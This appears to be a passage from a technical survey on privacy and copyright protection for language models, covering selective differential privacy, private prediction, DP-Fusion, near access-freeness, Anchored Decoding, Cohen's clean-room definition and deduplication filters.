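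If a customer's email has 200 tokens and seven of them are the digits of a phone number, ordinary DP-SGD limits what the model can learn from all 200. The selective version lets the model learn from the other 193 without that limit. The model could then learn the name of the library's architect from a single document if nobody had marked the name as sensitive. Shi and colleagues report that selective training produced better language models and dialogue systems than ordinary private training, and that the models withstood the attacks tested.

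The guarantee depends entirely on the labels. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) notes that neither the definition nor the training method works without a policy function to supply them. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard software missed 3.9% of the private passages in a set of court judgments. At that rate, if the misses were independent, someone named 20 times would have a 55% chance of at least one unprotected mention. In practice, the software may miss an unusual name every time.

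Better software would solve only part of the problem, because a sentence can reveal private information without containing a name, an identifying number or a medical term. For example, "I'll be on crutches for six weeks after Tuesday" reveals an operation. Marking every sentence that might reveal something about someone would bring back most of the noise that the selective method was meant to avoid.

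### Protecting answers instead of parameters

DP-SGD protects the people in the training data even from someone who copies the model's parameters. A company that keeps its model on its own servers may not need that much protection. Under private prediction, which Cynthia Dwork and Vitaly Feldman described in 2018, the differential privacy guarantee applies to the model's answers, and the parameters stay secret.

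One way to do this resembles PATE. The company divides its documents among, say, 100 groups and fine-tunes a separate model on each. To generate each token, it limits how far each model's probabilities can differ from those of a public model, averages the results and samples from the average. Any one document affects only one of the 100 models. Thareja and colleagues describe two such systems, SubMix and PMixED. PMixED needs no added noise because sampling the token already supplies the necessary randomness.

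The disadvantage is that every generated token adds to the privacy loss, whereas a privately trained model can answer unlimited questions with no further loss. If each token has a pure ε of 0.01 and each answer has 500 tokens, the advanced composition formula with δ = 10⁻⁶ gives a total ε of about 14 after 100 answers and 62 after 1,000. A popular chatbot would use up any reasonable privacy budget in minutes. SubMix can also use up its budget early because its privacy accounting depends on the data, a problem that PMixED avoids.

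A company can instead use up the privacy budget once by generating a fixed collection of synthetic text, either through private prediction or from a model fine-tuned with DP-SGD. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, anyone can then read the text or train on it without further privacy loss. As with private training, the text will probably omit a fact that appears in only one document, but it may still include a client's name that appears in 50 emails.

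### Secrets in a prompt

Private training does not cover documents that a user or a search tool puts into a model's prompt. DP-Fusion limits how much sensitive words in a prompt can affect the text the model writes. Its main use is to paraphrase a confidential document for release:

1. Mark the sensitive tokens and sort them into groups, such as names, dates and case numbers.
2. Run the model on a version with all of them blanked out. Call its next-token probabilities p_pub.
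3. For each group, run the model on a version that reveals only that group. Call these probabilities p_priv.
4. Mix the two as λ·p_priv + (1 − λ)·p_pub, with the largest λ that keeps the Rényi divergence from p_pub below a set limit.
5. Average the mixtures for all the groups, sample a token and repeat.

Suppose dates are the only group, and the original says that a man was born in 1971. The model gives "1971" a probability of 1% when the date is hidden and 95% when it is visible. The mixture can give "1971" a probability of at most about 4.2% under the loosest limit that Thareja and colleagues tested, a divergence of 0.1, and at most about 2.0% under the strictest, 0.01.

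The privacy losses add up over as many as 900 tokens. Thareja and colleagues report values of ε from 16 to 66 at δ = 0.001. Values that large guarantee very little privacy, so their attacks are better evidence of protection than the theorem. They tested the attacks on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had already marked the private details. The attacker knew everything except one group of details and had to pick the right values from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Perplexity measures how well each method predicts the original document, and a perfect score is 1.

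| Method | Perplexity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the full document, with an instruction to protect privacy | 1.03 | 63% |
| Paraphrase of the redacted document | 1.46 | 28% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest limit | 1.46 | 26% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest limit | 1.43 | 29% |
| DP-Prompt, an earlier private method | 8.44 | 29% |

DP-Fusion is far better than the earlier private method but at best slightly better than simple redaction. When a language model judged which of two paraphrases kept more information, it preferred DP-Fusion to redaction 56% of the time at the loosest privacy limit and 45% at the strictest. Thareja and colleagues explain that the court judgments being paraphrased contain few private words, so redaction loses little. They report a larger advantage on medical text.

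The guarantee covers only the marked words and assumes that one group reveals nothing about another. That assumption can easily fail in a court judgment, where the case number may lead to the applicant's name. *Keeping secrets with differential privacy* (2026), published by the researchers' university, MBZUAI, says the researchers have since built their own software for marking sensitive words. Each new paraphrase of the same document also adds to the total ε.

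### Near access-freeness

A novelist who holds the copyright in a book may not mind if a model learns from it, as long as the model doesn't reproduce the prose. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposed a guarantee for this case called near access-freeness. To prove copying under US law, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Near access-freeness therefore compares the model with one that had no access to the work.

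For each protected work C, the developer names a safe model, safe_C, trained without C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x).

Suppose the safe model would write a certain paragraph of a novel with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰. A model with k = 20 can write it with probability at most 2⁻²⁸⁰, so it will almost certainly never do so. But if the user pastes the paragraph into the prompt and asks for a copy, the safe model will copy it too, so the definition allows the copying.

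The inequality looks like differential privacy with 2ᵏ in place of e^ε, but almost every part of it means something different.

| | Differential privacy | Near access-freeness |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit covers | The published result, such as all the parameters | The model's output for one prompt |
| What the comparison is with | The same procedure on a neighbouring dataset | A safe model that the developer chooses |
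| Direction | Both ways | Only outputs that are more likely than under the safe model |
| Source of randomness | The training procedure | The sampling of the output |
| What it protects | Any information about a unit | The wording of a work |
| Many questions | One guarantee covers them all | Each prompt has its own limit |

A model could therefore store its whole training set in its parameters and still be near access-free, provided it never printed the protected parts. The values of k can also be much larger than those of ε, because a few bits are enough to reveal a diagnosis but not to reproduce a poem. Conversely, a program that ignores its training data and always prints the same original poem satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that this program can fail near access-freeness, because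 the safe models might be very unlikely to print that poem.

Vyas and colleagues show how to build such a model without adding noise. The developer splits the data into two halves, with each protected work in only one of them, and trains a model on each half. For every possible output, the combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If each model has memorised a different novel and recites it half the time, but the two otherwise behave alike, the combined model will almost never recite either novel, because the model that wasn't trained on it gives its text a very low probability.

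| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller value | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel in the first half | 50% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Novel in the second half | almost 0 | 50% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| All other text | 50% | 50% | 50% | almost 100% |

Both novels disappear from the output. Other text becomes twice as likely as under either model, so k is 1. In general, k depends on how much the two models' output probabilities differ for a prompt.

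In a test on web text, Vyas and colleagues applied the method one token at a time to pairs of models with 350 million parameters. The combined model's loss was 3.16, slightly better than the separate models' 3.2. The average k was 0.23 per token, or 7% of the average uncertainty about the next token. If k stayed at that level throughout a passage, the chance of reproducing the passage by accident would still fall exponentially with its length. But the separate models were each trained on only half the data, and the method has to run both. If a work appears in as many as 50 documents, the general method needs 51 models, each trained on a small share of the data.

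*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids the split by using one small safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, it combines the safe model's probabilities with those of a large ordinary model, within a budget for how far the result may differ from the safe model. Unused budget carries over to later tokens. If the large model seems to have memorised the prompt, the answer starts with a debt against the budget, because copying tends to begin early in an answer.

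In tests on 16 novels still under copyright, the method closed at least three-quarters of the gap in copying between Llama 3.1 70B and the safe model. In a separate test on biographies, 53% of the factual claims in its output had support, compared with 9% for the safe model alone. Text generation was only about 1.1 times slower.

The proof is weaker than these results. It limits the average divergence over all outputs, not the ratio for each one. If K is the total budget in natural logarithms and the safe model gives a passage a probability of b, the combined model can still produce the passage with a probability of up to about

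(K + ln 2)/ln(1/b).

Suppose the passage has 200 tokens, the safe model gives each a probability of about one in twenty, and the budget is 1 per token. Then K is 200 and ln(1/b) is about 600, so the guarantee allows verbatim copying a third of the time. He and colleagues also give a version that limits every output. For the same protection, its text was more fluent but less accurate.

### Why copyright is not a kind of privacy

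Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that no rule of this kind can serve as a legal test for infringement, because copyright law often encourages people to use earlier works. Anyone may use a book whose copyright has expired, or the facts, ideas and methods in a new one. In the nineteenth century, the US Supreme Court let one author explain another's bookkeeping system using very similar charts. The law sometimes allows people to copy protected wording too. The rap group 2 Live Crew copied large parts of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the Court treated their version as a parody that could qualify as fair use. A model whose output stays close to that of a model not trained on the song will rarely write such a parody.

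The rules can also be too lenient. Andy Warhol made 16 works from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. Suppose a developer trains a model on Warhol's works but not on the photograph. Leaving out the photograph changes nothing, so the model is its own safe model and k is zero. Yet its output may still copy what was original in Goldsmith's photograph. To avoid this, Vyas and colleagues recommend leaving out related works together, but the developer then has to know which works are related.

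Choosing safe models that have seen the song and are allowed to parody it doesn't help much. The final model has to stay close to the safe model for every protected work, and any one of these safe models will block the parody if it gives it a very low probability. Elkin-Koren and colleagues would rather use such measurements to help courts judge how original a work is.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) makes the related argument that extracting a protected text from a model does not by itself prove that the model contains a copy in the legal sense. Courts have reached different conclusions about when training or using a model infringes copyright.

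### How a near access-free model can still copy

Aloni Cohen, one of the researchers who reconstructed the Diffix records, accepts that mathematics can't replace copyright law but still wants a condition strong enough to prevent copying. Cohen proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) that near access-freeness does not meet this condition.

The first proof uses a training program that stores every work under a summary of its ideas and prints the work when a prompt matches the summary. The developer splits the data as before, and a picture book is in the first half. Given the summary, the first model assigns the book a probability of 1 and every other text a probability of 0. The second model was not trained on the book and assigns it a probability of, say, 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each text leaves the book as the only possible output, and rescaling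 raises its probability from 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰ to 1. A user who types only the book's ideas, which copyright does not protect, therefore receives the whole book.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their k depends on the prompt and is 3,000 here. Cohen's second proof shows that a fixed, small k isn't enough either. In the proof, the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. A model that answers prompt number i with the i-th bit of a novel gives that bit a probability of 1, twice the safe model's 1/2, so k is 1 for every prompt. Someone who asks for each bit in turn gets the entire novel. With a smaller k, the model can only make the right bit slightly more likely than the wrong one, but the user can repeat each prompt and take the majority answer.

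Nobody would build either model by accident, and Cohen agrees that near access-freeness may work well in many ordinary settings. But users who rely on the guarantee alone can't tell whether their model is ordinary or like these two.

### The clean room

Cohen's alternative borrows from the software industry's "clean room" practice. Engineers building a compatible product are given a description of what the original does but no access to its code, so any similarity must be a coincidence.

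The definition uses a hypothetical model trained on data that excludes a work c and everything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, for every such c, the probability that they produce something substantially similar to c, or to any other protected work missing from the data, is at most β. A training program is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user's probability of copying any protected work with the real model is at most κ. This guarantee covers everything the user does, including asking thousands of questions.

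Differential privacy provides this protection if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any protected work. Removing that item gives a neighbouring dataset, so the chance of copying the work rises from at most β to at most e^ε·β + δ. Adding this up over the N protected works in the data, and allowing another β for works outside it, gives

κ = (e^ε·N + 1)β + N·δ.

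With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, someone who accepts a 10% risk needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, even if δ is negligible. Cohen prints 10⁻⁶, which doesn't follow from the formula. Cohen guesses that a careful person could achieve 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, so the guarantee is barely useful at this size. But the sum is pessimistic, because most of the 200,000 works are unlikely to be copied by someone writing a wedding speech.

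A golden dataset is the harder requirement. If two reviews in the dataset quote the same paragraph of a novel, the condition fails for that novel, though the guarantee still holds for other works. Cohen calls a golden dataset for pretraining hopeless but thinks one with tens of thousands of items is feasible for fine-tuning. Nobody can check that a user is blameless, either. Cohen therefore suggests a simpler rule for disputes, in which the developer pays if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts could check by examining the data.

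### Deduplication, filters and blocked output

Most developers rely on measures with no such guarantee. They delete duplicate documents, remove personal details before training, and stop the model from printing long passages of its training data.

Deleting duplicates from the training data addresses the main cause of memorisation. Vyas and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced memorisation but did not eliminate it, since a model can also memorise text it has seen only once. Deduplication also leaves paraphrases in place.

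Like selective differential privacy, filters for personal data protect only what they recognise. Even with the court judgments, where people had marked the private details by hand, the attacker did better than guessing after those details were redacted, probably because the surrounding words gave clues. Filters also don't stop a model from memorising the text they leave in. According to *VaultGemma*, Google filtered certain personal information out of Gemma 2's training data, but the model still memorised a measurable share of the passages that Google tested.

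A filter that blocks only exact copies of training data does not stop near copies. For example, a filter that blocks any run of ten words from the training data will allow a copied page in which every tenth word has been changed. Such a filter can also leak information, because a refusal to continue a letter suggests that the letter was in the training data.

He and colleagues tested a blocker of this kind with runs of three to ten words. It closed three-quarters of the copying gap for only one of six pairs of models, and in that case 37% of the model's factual claims had support, compared with 53% for Anchored Decoding. An instruction not to print copyrighted text never came close to that reduction, and with it one large model copied slightly more. The test slightly disadvantaged the blocker, which could compare each answer with only one retrieved passage. A developer with the full training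 data could block more copying, but not paraphrases.

These measures are still worth combining with a formal guarantee. Near access-freeness and the clean room both assume that few documents share the same protected text, and differential privacy protects a secret better the fewer times it appears.
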